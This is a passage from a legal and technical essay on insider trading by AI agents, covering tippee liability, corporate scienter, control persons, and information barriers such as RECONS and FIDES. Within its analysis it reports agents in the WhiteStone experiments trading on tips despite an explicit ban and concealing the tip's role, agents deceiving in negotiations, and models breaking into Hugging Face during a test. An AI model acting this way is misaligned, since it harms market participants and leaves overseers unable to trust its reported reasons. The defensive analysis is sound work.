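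The acquittal is a weak precedent. In November 2024 a judge on the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, said the ruling seemed "hard to defend" (Wood, 2024, *7th Circ. Takes Issue With Atty's Insider Trading Acquittal*). The following month Sargent settled with the SEC without admitting or denying the allegations. The *Final Judgment as to Defendant David S. Sargent* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, 2024) orders him to pay a penalty of $215,174.90.

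The same appeals court had already upheld a tippee's conviction after the tipper's acquittal, as LexPlug's *United States v. Ryan D. Evans* summarises. In *Evans*, one jury acquitted the tipper and another convicted the tippee. Two juries can reasonably disagree about the same breach, so these verdicts are easier to reconcile than those of the single jury in *Klundt*. But American courts often let even a single jury's inconsistent verdicts stand, since the jurors may have been lenient to one defendant.

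Different charges can also explain a split verdict. In *Blaszczak*, the jury acquitted the tipper on all the insider trading charges and convicted three tippees only under the statute for which the judge required no personal benefit, according to Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Confirms Easier Path to Insider Trading Convictions*. Those convictions were later overturned for other reasons. The opposite result, in *United States v. Tavlin*, is less puzzling. A jury convicted the alleged tipper and acquitted one alleged recipient, which makes sense if the recipient did not know enough.

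Sargent pointed to Klundt's acquittal, but a trader who received news from an AI agent could not do the same, because an AI agent cannot stand trial.

### A chatbot names the target

Suppose a junior banker pastes the Brightwater papers into a public chatbot to get help with a memo. The provider stores the text so that the chatbot can use it in other conversations. Weeks later a stranger asks which companies might be takeover targets, the chatbot names Brightwater, and the stranger buys its shares.

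The Second Circuit considered two similar hypotheticals in *Obus*. In the first, a commuter on a train talks too loudly about confidential business, and an eavesdropper trades on it. The court found it hard to see this as more than negligence, or to see any benefit to the commuter. In the second, the commuter knows that a friend who trades for a living is within earshot. A jury might then find that the commuter spoke recklessly, or even made the friend a gift of the information.

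A careless upload is closer to the first example. The banker had no recipient in mind who could trade, and the memo the banker got in return for disclosing the papers was for the bank's own work. The memo looks like a benefit only if one reads *Dirks* very literally. The second example is like a banker who uploads the papers so that a friend can ask the chatbot for them. The stranger might then get the same answer as the friend.

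For an ordinary merger, the likely results are:

| What the stranger knows | Careless upload | Upload meant as a gift to a friend |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the chatbot named Brightwater | Not liable | Not liable |
| The answer quotes a confidential board paper | Probably not liable | Possible civil liability; criminal liability doubtful |
| Who uploaded the papers, and why | Probably not liable | Civil and criminal liability both plausible |

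In the first row, the stranger has little reason for suspicion. Chatbots usually answer from public material and also make things up, so a name alone looks like a guess. A professional investor who received the exact price and date would have more reason to be suspicious.

The careless column stays the same because the stranger's knowledge cannot make up for a missing breach. Even a stranger who knows that the board paper is secret has no tipper whose duty he or she could inherit. Conscious avoidance would not help the SEC here either, because it can stand in for the stranger's knowledge of a breach but not for the breach itself.

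In the gift column, the outcome depends on what the stranger knew. The quoted board paper may be enough for the SEC to argue that the stranger had reason to know of a breach. But it does not reveal that the banker was doing a friend a favour, so a criminal case would probably fail under *Newman*. A stranger who traded knowing about the favour would lose that defence, although no court has decided whether information left in a chatbot as a gift to one person makes a tippee of everyone else who finds it.

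How the stranger got the answer could also matter. If the stranger posed as a member of the deal team to get past the chatbot's restrictions, the SEC could try to build a case on that lie without a tipper, as it did against the hacker in *Dorozhko*. If Arden had already taken substantial steps towards a tender offer, Rule 14e-3 would change the result in the careless column. A stranger who read the board paper would have reason to know that the news came from the bidder, and could be liable for trading on it even though the upload was an accident.

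## Whether an agent's knowledge counts as its owner's

The fund's trading agent, at the end of the bank's chain, reads the summary of Arden's bid and buys Brightwater shares. No human at the fund has read the summary. Suppose that somebody earlier in the chain breached a duty by disclosing the news, so the chain does contain a tipper.

The fund can hardly deny that it bought the shares. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 allows an "electronic agent" to form a binding contract without human review, as long as its action is legally attributable to the person it binds. The agent's trades are easy to attribute to a fund that gave it an account and told it to trade. It is harder to attribute knowledge to the fund. The fund is liable for insider trading only if it bought "on the basis of" the tip and had scienter, and courts normally decide both by looking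 at what a human knew.

### Use, possession and awareness

Axelrod and Engelmyer's *Prosecuting Insider Trading in the AI Era* traces the appeals courts' disagreement over "on the basis of" to three decisions from the 1990s. In *United States v. Teicher* (1993), the defendant claimed that public information had drawn him to the shares, and objected that the jury could convict him for merely possessing the tips. The Second Circuit rejected the objection and required only "knowing possession".

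In *SEC v. Adler* (1998), the Eleventh Circuit required proof that the insider used the information, but held that possessing it raises a "strong inference" of use, which the insider can rebut. The Ninth Circuit also required proof of use in *United States v. Smith* (1998), but refused to adopt *Adler*'s inference because *Smith* was a criminal case, where presumptions of fact are not allowed.

The SEC tried to end the disagreement in 2000 with the awareness test in Rule 10b5-1, but some courts carried on as before. Axelrod and Engelmyer point out that the Eighth Circuit required actual use in 2008 without citing the rule, and that the Eleventh Circuit ignored it in 2016 and relied on *Adler* again. Horwich (2024) argues in *The Myriad Ways SEC Rule 10b5-1 Is Invalid* that the rule exceeds the SEC's powers. The Supreme Court has never chosen between the standards, but in 2024 it stopped requiring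 judges to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Axelrod and Engelmyer think this change could lead more courts to require use.

An expert may be able to replay a software agent's decision without the tip, which nobody can do with a human trader's. Suppose the expert restores the fund's agent, instructions and data as they were on the morning of the trade, then runs the agent 100 times with the summary and 100 times without it. The agent buys Brightwater in 90 of the runs with the summary and 60 of the runs without it. If the summary never discourages the agent from buying, about 60 of the 90 purchases would have happened anyway, and the tip caused the other 30. The chance that the tip caused the fund's actual purchase is then 30 ÷ 90, or one in three, which is too low for a civil case if the SEC has to show that the tip caused the purchase. If the agent had bought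 in only 20 of the runs without the summary, the chance would be 70 ÷ 90, or 78%.

A court might accept less than this, such as proof that the tip contributed to the decision. The experiment also works only if the fund can still run the same version of the model on the same data. But it shows that use, which is harder to prove than awareness with human defendants, could be easier to prove with an agent. An experiment can help show whether the tip caused the agent's decision, while proving awareness raises the question of whether software can be aware of anything.

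### Whose awareness counts

Under Rule 10b5-1, a trade is based on material nonpublic information if "the person making the purchase or sale" was aware of that information. The fund is a legal person and the agent is not, so what the agent has read matters only if it counts as the fund's awareness. No court has decided whether it does.

| The tip when the agent buys | Did the tip affect the trade? | Was the fund aware? |
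|---|---|---|
| In the fund's database, but unopened | No | Probably not |
| The agent read it and would have bought anyway | No | Only if the agent's reading counts as the fund's |
| The agent read it and bought because of it | Yes | Only if the agent's reading counts as the fund's |
| A manager read it and then approved the trade | Depends on the manager's reasons | Yes |

The fund's lawyers would argue that "aware" describes a human mind, and that a file an agent has opened is no different from an unread email. The SEC would answer that the fund delegated both the reading and the decision to the agent, so when the fund traded, it knew what the agent had read for that decision. The fund's argument better fits the ordinary meaning of the word, but the SEC's better fits the purpose of the rule, because under the fund's reading any fund could escape the rule by keeping its staff away from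 whatever its agents read.

The rule also has a defence for companies and other entities. Under the text in the eCFR, the fund must show that "the individual making the investment decision" was unaware of the information, and that it had reasonable policies to prevent such individuals from trading illegally. The defence suits a bank whose merger team knows a secret that its traders do not. It also suggests that a firm can be aware of something through one employee while another makes the trade, since otherwise the firm would not need it.

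When an agent picks the trade, it is unclear who "the individual" is. Gervais and Nay (2026) observe in *The Phantom Agent* that "individual" in a statute usually means a human being, so the agent is unlikely to qualify. If there is no such individual, the fund may be unable to use the defence, since it has the burden of proof. The fund would prefer to name the manager who instructed the agent and knew nothing about Brightwater. But if a court accepted this, a fund could satisfy the first half of the defence by delegating the decision, and the defence would then depend on whether its policies were reasonable. It would be hard to call a policy reasonable if it controlled what human traders read but ignored what the agent read.

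A second defence covers trades under a plan that the trader adopted before becoming aware of the information. The plan may use a "computer program" to set the amount, price and date. When the SEC adopted the rule, it said the defences were for cases in which the information clearly played no part in the decision to trade. A program that reads tips and acts on them does not fit that description, although the literal wording of the rule could cover a fund that switched on its agent in March and whose agent read the tip in May.

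A fund that keeps adjusting its agent would also find the conditions for the plan defence awkward. The fund must wait 30 days after adopting a plan before trading, and any change to the amount, price or timing of the trades counts as a new plan. Rewriting the agent's instructions every week could restart the waiting period each time. The defence is much better suited to a fixed formula, such as one that buys 1,000 shares whenever the price falls below $20.

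### The independent-analysis defence

A human trader might try to use an AI as an alibi. Axelrod and Engelmyer imagine someone who has inside information about a company, asks an AI about its shares, and receives a detailed analysis that supports buying. If the government brings charges, the trader cites the analysis as the reason for the trade. They note that a trader could have done the same with web searches ten years ago, but AI makes it much easier to produce a coherent case for buying, which may be enough to create reasonable doubt.

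The defence does little under the possession or awareness standard, because a second reason to trade doesn't help a trader who knew the secret. The court in *Teicher* rejected essentially the same argument, based on public information instead of an AI's advice. The defence could work under the use standard, but the trader's chat history may undermine it. A trader who asked only about Brightwater, an hour after hearing about the bid, has created evidence that the tip prompted the question. The defence would be more convincing from a trader who had followed the same AI's recommendations on 50 companies for a year.

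The analysis must also be independent of the tip, so the fund's agent cannot provide it after reading the summary, even if its report mentions only public facts. In the WhiteStone experiments, teams that traded nearly always concealed the tip's role, so an agent's stated reasons are weak evidence of its actual ones. A recommendation from a separate agent with access only to public information would be better evidence, especially if it was made before the tip arrived.

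### What employers inherit from employees

If a human trader at the fund had read the summary, recognised it as stolen news and bought shares for the fund, the fund could be liable even if its managers knew nothing. Under the doctrine of respondeat superior, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit within the scope of their work. Gervais and Nay argue that the same reasoning applies to AI. An employer who delegates more tasks takes on more risk, so a firm that gives its agent a broad system prompt should bear the risk of whatever the agent does to carry it out.

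This works well for contracts and many ordinary torts. It works less well for fraud, because respondeat superior makes an employer liable for a wrong that the employee has already committed. A human trader's fraud includes the trader's own scienter, or guilty state of mind. If an AI agent has no scienter, its purchase alone is not a fraud for which the fund can be liable under this doctrine. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American agency law, also treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents in the legal sense. The fund would then be responsible for the purchase as its own act, but the scienter would have to come from its people.

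A prosecutor might try to establish that state of mind by combining what several employees know. Suppose one of the fund's engineers knows that the agent receives documents from the bank, a lawyer knows that such documents are often confidential, and a manager knows that the agent has just bought Brightwater. None of them suspects anything. Under the "collective knowledge" doctrine, a court adds up what a company's employees know and treats the total as the company's knowledge.

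Courts disagree about how far a company can be treated as knowing the sum of what its employees know. Gervais and Nay treat this as an accepted legal fiction and cite *United States v. Bank of New England*, a 1987 appeals decision. But an article on Mondaq about AI agents and criminal law quotes a 2009 ruling against the tobacco company Philip Morris, in which another appeals court held that corporate criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". In a 2026 securities fraud trial in Texas against Exxon's former chief executive and two other former officers, the judge told the jury that it could not find corporate scienter by combining what different employees knew. Goodwin's *Securities Snapshot* (2026) reports that the jury found for the defence on every claim, though it is unclear from the verdict how much that instruction mattered.

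These positions may be closer than they look. Combining facts to decide what a company knew is a smaller step than combining innocent people's knowledge to create an intention to deceive. Insider trading requires that intention, so the doctrine would probably not help much against the fund.

An agent also changes the problem that the doctrine was meant to solve, which is that in a large company the pieces of information may never come together in one mind. A single agent can have the confidentiality warning, the takeover price and the order to buy in the same working text. The court then only has to decide whether what the software holds counts as knowledge at all, without combining what different people knew. In the running example, even the agent lacks one piece, because the bank's summary left out the warning.

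### Finding scienter

Michael and colleagues would look for scienter in the people behind the software. The law can sometimes treat a firm as knowing what its staff know when they act within their responsibilities, though it does not automatically attribute everything an employee knows to the firm. For example, if an engineer knowingly connects the trading agent to a confidential deal file, the fund may be treated as having the knowledge that the SEC needs.

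They also suggest asking whether people designed a system that "foreseeably" lets MNPI influence trades. This is a good question for a compliance department, but foreseeability is a test for negligence, which is not enough for securities fraud. An engineer who should have foreseen the leak but did not was only negligent. An engineer who connected the agent to a stream of bank documents after a colleague had warned that some of them were confidential would be closer to reckless.

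Gervais and Nay go further and would let a court treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. They separate this attribution from legal status, so the AI gains no rights and pays no penalties, and responsibility stays with the people and companies behind it. A court would weigh five factors:

- **Autonomy:** how far the system's behaviour goes beyond what a human directed.
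- **Goal persistence:** whether it keeps pursuing an objective when it meets obstacles.
- **Reliance:** whether its design leads people to trust it.
- **Opacity:** whether anyone can explain or reconstruct what it did.
- **Context:** whether it works in a risky field, such as finance, or with vulnerable people.

They support the second factor with an experiment in which AI agents faced a series of failures and kept to their original goal in all 50 trials. In another experiment, agents negotiating with each other used deception that nobody had programmed.

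The factors mostly favour treating the conduct of the fund's agent as intentional. The agent chooses its own trades, pursues returns and works in finance, and its reasoning is hard to reconstruct. Reliance hardly matters, because the people who sell to it on an exchange don't know it exists. But the result would be almost the same for an agent that bought Brightwater for lawful reasons, because the factors mainly describe what kind of system the agent is. Insider trading depends on what the agent knew about one piece of news. Even if a court accepted that the agent bought the shares intentionally, the SEC would have to show that somebody knew or had reason to know of the breach.

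*When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that the five factors are not an established test. Nay also has a commercial interest in the subject, since he runs Norm Ai, which he says is building legal infrastructure for AI agents (Nay, 2026, *The legal infrastructure for AI agents*).

For criminal law, Gervais and Nay reject attributing a guilty mind to the AI and would look for recklessness in the decision to deploy it. As evidence accumulates that agents pursue their goals in unexpected ways, firms can less plausibly claim that they were unaware of the risk, and a firm that refuses to test its agent may be wilfully blind. The WhiteStone results are evidence of this kind, and should make it harder for a fund to claim surprise when its agent trades on a tip. But a fund can know that agents sometimes do this without knowing that its own agent has a particular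 tip, and for a criminal conviction the Second Circuit requires knowledge of both the breach and the tipper's benefit.

### When no person is behind the trade

Joseph Hall, a partner at the law firm Davis Polk, doubts that existing law is enough and calls the problem "the vanishing defendant" in *Agentic AI And Securities Law* (Hall, 2026). He argues, in a passage quoted in Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* (2026), that securities law depends on attributing conduct to people and assessing their intent and control. He describes an agent that makes and carries out plans over long periods as "a direct collision" with a system that has to identify who decided what, and why. According to Davis Polk, he wants Congress to act promptly because he thinks the alternative is the trial-and-error enforcement that regulators used for crypto.

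A real incident followed a month later, when Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an intrusion into its systems on July 16, 2026. It could tell that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not whose. Cameron, in *The five-day gap*, reports that OpenAI identified the models as its own on July 21. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka explains that OpenAI had been testing the models' general hacking ability in an isolated environment, and that nobody had asked them to break into a real company. Hall, in *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, asks how regulators would respond to a similar incident in the markets, and whether anything could replace scienter if no person is behind a financial crime.

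The comparison is useful but imperfect. Regulators would usually find the owner of a trading agent more quickly, because trades go through named accounts. An insider trading case would still have a defendant, the fund that made the profit, but it would lack scienter, a guilty state of mind. OpenAI's staff also chose to run the test, so Michael and colleagues would have people to investigate. But if those people took sensible precautions, there would be no scienter under Michael and colleagues' approach, and Hall is worried about this case.

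Several writers would fill the gap by relying less on intent. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin warn that if liability depends on intention, people could gain immunity by using an AI. They would hold people and companies that use AI agents to objective standards such as negligence or strict liability. The Mondaq article suggests that legislatures could lower the mental state required for some crimes to negligence, or extend a doctrine from food and drug law under which company officers can be guilty of minor offences without intent.

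Choudhuri, in *Securities Regulation and Artificial Intelligence*, objects that blanket liability for conduct no one could have foreseen would discourage useful AI. She proposes a sliding scale based on the system's purpose, its autonomy, and how closely people supervise it. A company would be strictly liable if it used autonomous AI, without meaningful safeguards, to prepare the documents for selling its shares to the public. If it used closely supervised AI to help draft routine disclosures, it would be liable only with scienter. She does not say where an agent that trades on a tip falls on the scale, but a largely unsupervised one would presumably be near the strict end.

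A negligence standard seems the most defensible of these for civil penalties. It would remove the advantage of keeping humans ignorant, and a fund that took proper care would still have a defence. It would be harder to justify for prison sentences. The Mondaq article notes that constitutional due process generally requires some personal blameworthiness before a court can punish someone for another's act. Courts cannot adopt a negligence standard for insider trading under Rule 10b-5, so the change would have to come from Congress.

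### Control persons

Two sections of the Securities Exchange Act already extend liability to people who control a violator. Under Section 20(a), a controller is liable to the same extent as the person controlled, unless the controller acted in good faith and did not induce the violation. Under Section 21A, a court can fine an insider trader up to three times the profit gained or loss avoided. The court can also fine the controller up to that amount or $1 million before inflation adjustments, whichever is higher. If a trader made $2 million for a fund, each fine could reach $6 million.

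Under Section 21A, an employer or other person who controls a trader can be liable if the SEC shows that the controller knew or recklessly disregarded that the trader was likely to break the law, and failed to take appropriate steps to stop it. Employing the trader is not enough by itself. A broker or investment adviser can also be liable if it knowingly or recklessly failed to maintain the controls the law requires and this failure substantially contributed to the violation.

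Both sections require a controlled *person* who broke the law. The Act's definition of "person" covers humans, companies and government bodies, so an agent acting alone does not qualify, even though a fund certainly controls its trading agent, arguably more completely than it controls any employee. If an employee uses the agent to trade on a tip, the employee is the controlled person and the fund may be the controller. If a court decides that the fund itself broke the law, its executives or parent company may be liable as controllers. If neither happens, there is no violation for which anyone can be held liable.

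The recklessness test in Section 21A would suit AI agents quite well. A fund that knew its agent was likely to trade on tips and did nothing is much like a firm that ignored warnings about a rogue trader. Congress could cover such a fund by extending the section to software a firm controls, which would be a smaller change than defining a new mental state for machines.

### The executive order and the California law

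Neither of two recent American measures on AI agents settles whether an agent's knowledge counts as its owner's. Section 4 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), instructs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including by "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data" that someone later uses for a crime.

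Section 4 would cover a fund manager who sends an agent into the bank's deal room with a stolen password. But it sets priorities for enforcing existing criminal laws, including those on computer fraud and wire fraud, and creates no new offence or rule for attributing an agent's knowledge to its owner. It also refers to people who use or employ AI for illegal access, which does not obviously describe a fund whose agent received the tip in an ordinary document.

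California's law looks more relevant. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, as published by Public.Law, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The law took effect on January 1, 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts says it removes a defence that some AI developers had tried to use. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

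Suppose an investor who sold Brightwater shares sues the fund. In a claim under state law, the California law would prevent the fund from arguing that its agent made the trade on its own. The fund could still argue that nobody there knew about the bid, because that disputes the investor's proof of scienter rather than blaming the AI. Lee and colleagues call the statute narrow and note that it does not create strict liability. A state law also cannot change the elements of a federal fraud claim, so it would not help the investor prove one under Rule 10b-5.

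### The user, the firm and the developer

Gervais and Nay would divide responsibility according to what each party controls. Developers shape a model's behaviour through training, deploying firms decide what it can access and which safeguards apply, and users decide what to ask of it and how much to rely on it.

At the fund, the user is the manager who gives the agent its goal. A manager who tells it to find undervalued companies and never sees the tip probably lacks scienter. That can change if the manager reads the agent's log the morning after the first purchase and finds the news about Brightwater. Keeping the shares is still generally safe, but letting the agent buy more is risky because the manager now knows the news and can stop the purchases. The same applies to a Robinhood customer whose agent traded on a rumour overnight.

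The firm that deploys the agent bears the most responsibility, because it receives the profit and decides what the agent can read. If nobody at the firm knew about the tip or recklessly ignored the danger, a fraud case against the firm would depend on a court treating the agent's knowledge as the firm's own. The SEC may find it easier to show that the firm breached its separate duty to maintain controls on material nonpublic information.

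The model's developer is usually the hardest party to hold liable for insider trading. It did not trade, it probably owed the bank's client no duty, and it had no reason to know about Brightwater. Its knowledge that the model sometimes trades on tips in tests may matter more in a claim for defective design. Lee and colleagues describe *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a wrongful-death case about a teenager in which a federal judge in Florida allowed several claims about a chatbot's design to proceed in 2025, without deciding that the chatbot had intentions. Investors who lost money on a trade would face different obstacles.

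Developers also cannot always rely on a user's permission. Baker McKenzie describes an online marketplace's lawsuit against the developer of an AI browser agent that used customers' accounts to enter password-protected parts of the marketplace's site. The trial court was not persuaded that the agent necessarily inherits the user's right to enter. It ordered the developer to stop the agent's access, but the order is on hold during an appeal.

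Sometimes one company develops a model, deploys it and gives it its task, as OpenAI did with the models that broke into Hugging Face. If a developer's own agent traded on a tip during a test, the developer could not blame a customer's instructions or another firm's permissions. But the SEC would still have to find someone at the company who knew about the tip or recklessly ignored the risk.

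## Information barriers and the firm's duty to prevent misuse

A financial firm can break the law by guarding restricted information badly, even if nobody trades on it. Section 15(g) of the Securities Exchange Act, as printed in the U.S. Code (2017), requires every registered broker or dealer to "establish, maintain, and enforce written policies and procedures" reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of MNPI by the firm or people associated with it. Section 204A of the Investment Advisers Act, which Congress added in 1988, places almost the same duty on investment advisers. Neither section mentions a tipper, a personal benefit, a completed trade or a guilty state of mind.

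In the running example, both the bank and the fund's manager could have a duty to prevent misuse. If the bank's takeover business is a registered broker-dealer, the bank must control what information leaves the deal room. If the fund's manager is a registered adviser, it must control what its trading agent reads and uses. The SEC could therefore bring a case against either firm over its controls even in version (a), where there is probably no tipper. A retail customer whose agent trades on a rumour has no such duty.

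The duty seems to cover accidental leaks by software. The bank's policies have to prevent violations of the Exchange Act, and a leak makes one more likely because the next person to read the summary may recognise the news and sell it. The bank could argue that the duty covers only misuse "in violation of this chapter", meaning misuse that breaks the Act, and that an accidental leak doesn't break it, but this argument seems weak.

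### What counts as reasonable

According to Michael and colleagues, courts decide what "reasonably" requires partly by looking at what other firms in the industry do, and those practices are still taking shape for AI agents. A bank therefore can't ensure compliance by following a checklist, and the SEC can't cite a settled one against it. Both sections also consider the nature of the firm's business, so a bank with a trading desk and a hundred live deals needs stronger barriers than an adviser with three employees.

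A reasonable barrier can fail without making the firm liable. Michael and colleagues would assess whether the firm designed, implemented, tested and enforced controls that suited its technology and data. Under the rules requiring such controls, the SEC only needs to show that misuse was foreseeable and the controls were inadequate, so Michael and colleagues think these rules may be a more direct risk to firms than an insider trading claim. The same policies also matter for the Rule 10b5-1 defence for firms whose decision-maker was unaware of the information.

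### The case against Virtu

The SEC's case against Virtu shows that a firm can face charges over its information barriers without any allegation that someone traded on leaked information. Virtu Americas executed orders for large institutions and also traded for its own profit. The SEC (2023) alleged that from about January 2018 to early April 2019, practically anyone at the firm, including its own traders, could open a database of customers' completed trades using two sets of widely shared generic usernames and passwords.

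The database showed who had traded what, at which price and in what volume. To illustrate the risk, the SEC described how a trader could notice a large customer buying all day, guess that the buying would continue the next day, and buy first. The SEC did not say that any trader had done this. It charged Virtu Americas under Section 15(g) and accused the firm and its parent company of misleading customers about the barriers. Sidley's *U.S. SEC Files Litigated Charges Against Broker-Dealer and Parent for Misleading Disclosures* (2023) explains that the SEC wanted Virtu to give up commissions it might not have earned without those statements.

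The SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025) records that the agency sued on September 12, 2023, and amended its complaint on January 12, 2024, and that the court entered the final consent judgment on December 2, 2025. Some accounts mistakenly date the settlement to 2023. Virtu Americas agreed to a $2.5 million penalty and a permanent injunction against violating Section 15(g), without admitting or denying the allegations. The SEC dropped all its other claims, including those against the parent company.

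The case did little to clarify what "reasonable" means. According to Law360's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Virtu Financial Inc. et al*, Virtu attacked the suit as "hypothetical", but in August 2024 the judge refused to dismiss it, saying that the parties needed to gather evidence on whether the safeguards were reasonable. The parties settled before any court decided that question. At the hearing, both sides agreed that Section 15(g) had no precedent on point, according to the National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025). The article also notes that the SEC's current leadership has often avoided cases without fraud, yet here it kept the Section 15(g) claim and dropped the fraud claims.

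A bank could easily repeat Virtu's alleged mistake with AI agents. If all its agents log in to the deal room through one service account, the trading desk's agent has the same access as the deal agent, and the logs may not show which of them opened a file. A bank that tells clients its agents work behind an information barrier when they don't would also risk a fraud charge, since the provisions the SEC used against Virtu require only negligence.

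### What a barrier between agents consists of

Barriers between human bankers and traders rely on separate floors, locked files and lists of who knows about each deal. The equivalent barrier for AI agents has four main parts.

- **Separate data stores.** Each deal has its own files, search index and agent memory. Michael and colleagues also suggest encrypting restricted data separately.
- **Permissions.** Each agent has its own identity and can open only what its task needs. The scheduling agent can see when Arden's directors are free, but not the deal notes. Permissions must also cover people, since a trader who can question the deal agent doesn't need access to its files.
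- **Labels.** Each document carries a record of who may read it, and any summary or note made from the document inherits that record.
- **Logs.** The system records what each agent read and sent, in a form that compliance staff can check against trades.

These controls depend on the bank having an accurate inventory of its secrets, because the software can't restrict the Brightwater file if nobody has recorded that it is confidential. Michael and colleagues recommend recording each data set's source, restrictions and date of receipt, along with the securities it affects. The date is useful because old information is less likely to be material.

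An agent without permission to open a file can't read it through the normal route, however it interprets its instructions. Many firms will be tempted to replace these measures with a sentence in the agent's prompt, such as "do not use confidential information from other deals", but that works only if the agent recognises the information as confidential and then obeys. The scheduling agent's summary dropped the confidentiality warning, so the next agent may not know the information is confidential. An agent may also disobey, as the WhiteStone teams did when they traded despite an explicit ban.

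An instruction can also be too narrow. An agent told only "Do not trade Brightwater" could still buy shares in a similar company whose price will probably rise when the bid becomes public, a practice lawyers call shadow trading. Michael and colleagues point out that a confidentiality agreement may forbid using deal information for any financial benefit, so the bank has to restrict the information itself as well as trades in one company's shares.

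### One knowledge base for several deals

Cross-deal contamination can start with an ordinary search that works as designed, without any attack on the system. Suppose the bank keeps all its deals in one knowledge base and also advises Calder, a cold-storage company looking for a buyer. Calder's agent searches the knowledge base for recent prices in the industry. Such a search typically ranks passages by how closely their meaning matches the question, and the best match is a memo about Arden's offer for Brightwater at 40% above the market price. The agent puts the figure into its advice to Calder.

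Deleting the memo afterwards may not help, because agents may already have copied the figure into their notes. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026), information leaks from one session to another by default when a system's memory has no mandatory labels. The paper proposes labelling everything that agents write to memory or retrieve from it, as well as the channels through which they reply. The software would then block a transfer if the information's label didn't match the channel's.

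The paper's example has three levels: untrusted, internal and confidential. Those levels alone would not separate Arden's memo from Calder's files, because both are confidential and an agent cleared for that level could read both. A bank needs labels that identify the deal or list the permitted readers.

### A filter that checks the recipient

If a bank can't separate its agents completely, it can screen what they send each other. Ogundoyin and Ikram built a filter called RECONS that examines each message, tool call and memory entry before it moves on. Applied to the running example, it would work like this:

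1. **Detect.** Pattern matching, a model that recognises names and other entities, and a language model search the text for protected facts. They find "Brightwater" in a message from the deal agent.
2. **Decide.** The filter checks whether this recipient may have this fact. Another agent on the deal team may, but the scheduling agent may not.
3. **Transform.** If the recipient may not have it, the filter replaces the fact with a code or pseudonym, rewrites the sentence in vaguer terms, or deletes the fact.

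They tested the filter on 405 scenarios that they had not used to develop it. In these scenarios, protected facts appeared 34,581 times where the filter should have stopped them and 303 times where it should have let them through. They compared the filter with Presidio, an open tool that finds and removes standard types of personal data, and with blanket redaction, which removes every protected fact it detects, whoever the recipient is.

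| Filter | Forbidden disclosures that got through | Permitted disclosures kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | 0% |
| Presidio | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Blanket redaction | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS, ignoring the recipient | 29.81% | 100% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

RECONS stops about as much as blanket redaction and keeps far more of the disclosures the agents need. But all 303 permitted disclosures came from 10 scenarios, so the gap between 94.1% and 20.5% is only a rough estimate. The 0% in the first row is puzzling, because a system with no filter should keep every permitted disclosure.

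The fourth row suggests that checking the recipient contributed less than the filter's design implies. The version in that row used a fixed list of facts that agents may share with any recipient, and it let through only 0.56 percentage points more. Most of the advantage over blanket redaction therefore came from having a list of permitted facts at all. Checking the recipient would probably matter more in a bank, where nearly every deal secret is permitted for some agents and forbidden for others. In an earlier test on development data, the fixed list let 50 of 2,092 forbidden facts reach unauthorised agents, and the recipient check let none through.

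The filter's main weakness is detection. Of the 10,116 forbidden disclosures that got through, 95.5% were facts the first step failed to detect. The failure rate was 17.6% for names and similar details, 23.3% for identifiers such as account numbers, and 55.7% for facts that are sensitive because of their meaning, such as legal strategies and internal assessments. A takeover plan belongs in this last group. "Arden's board will approve the purchase on the 14th" contains no account number or other pattern that would identify it as sensitive.

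A rewritten message can still disclose restricted information. When the filter changed "pending harassment lawsuit" to "a pending legal matter", its own detector still classed the result as a disclosure. Similarly, a trader who reads that Arden has "a pending corporate transaction" learns that a deal is pending, even without the target's name.

### Labels that travel with the data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that labels every piece of data an agent handles. For confidentiality, the label can list the people or agents who may read the data. When an agent combines two sources, only those who may read both may read the result. Because a system like this tracks labels, it doesn't need to recognise a secret in the text.

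Suppose the banker, the deal agent and the scheduling agent may read the deal notes, while the banker, the scheduling agent and the analyst may read the board's calendar. If *R* is the set of permitted readers, then for a summary made from both:

*R*(summary) = *R*(notes) ∩ *R*(calendar) = {banker, scheduling agent}

The software lets the agent send the summary only if every recipient is in this set. The analyst is not, so the software blocks the message, and would do so even if the agent had paraphrased the description of the takeover beyond recognition. This check would have stopped the leak in version (a).

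It would also block harmless messages, because once the scheduling agent has read the deal notes, everything the agent writes inherits their label, including "Thursday at ten". FIDES deals with this by hiding restricted text from the main model and letting a second, isolated model answer narrow questions about it. The answer might be yes or no, or one item from a fixed list. An answer chosen from 40 meeting slots can carry at most log₂ 40, or about 5.3, bits of information. That is enough to set a meeting time but not to spell out the name Brightwater, so the bank could decide to release such answers to the analyst.

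The guarantee covers only direct flows of data, such as copying a secret into an email. Costa and colleagues state that someone who sees the order of an agent's tool calls may still infer something, and their model leaves out timing. They also assume that the users, the language model and the tools are trustworthy. In version (c), strict checks would still stop a disobedient agent from emailing the deal notes to the fund, but not from signalling the news through its choice of actions. The labels must also be correct, and they don't stop the analyst from repeating the news by telephone.

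A bank must also choose the right policy. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) developed FIDES further and let an agent send data if either every recipient may read it or no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it. *Flowsh* (2026), which describes a later system that tracks labels in the same way, explains that data can therefore still reach unauthorised readers as long as no attacker caused it. This policy is sensible protection against hackers, but it could permit the accident in version (a), which involved no attack. A bank would need to require the first condition every time.

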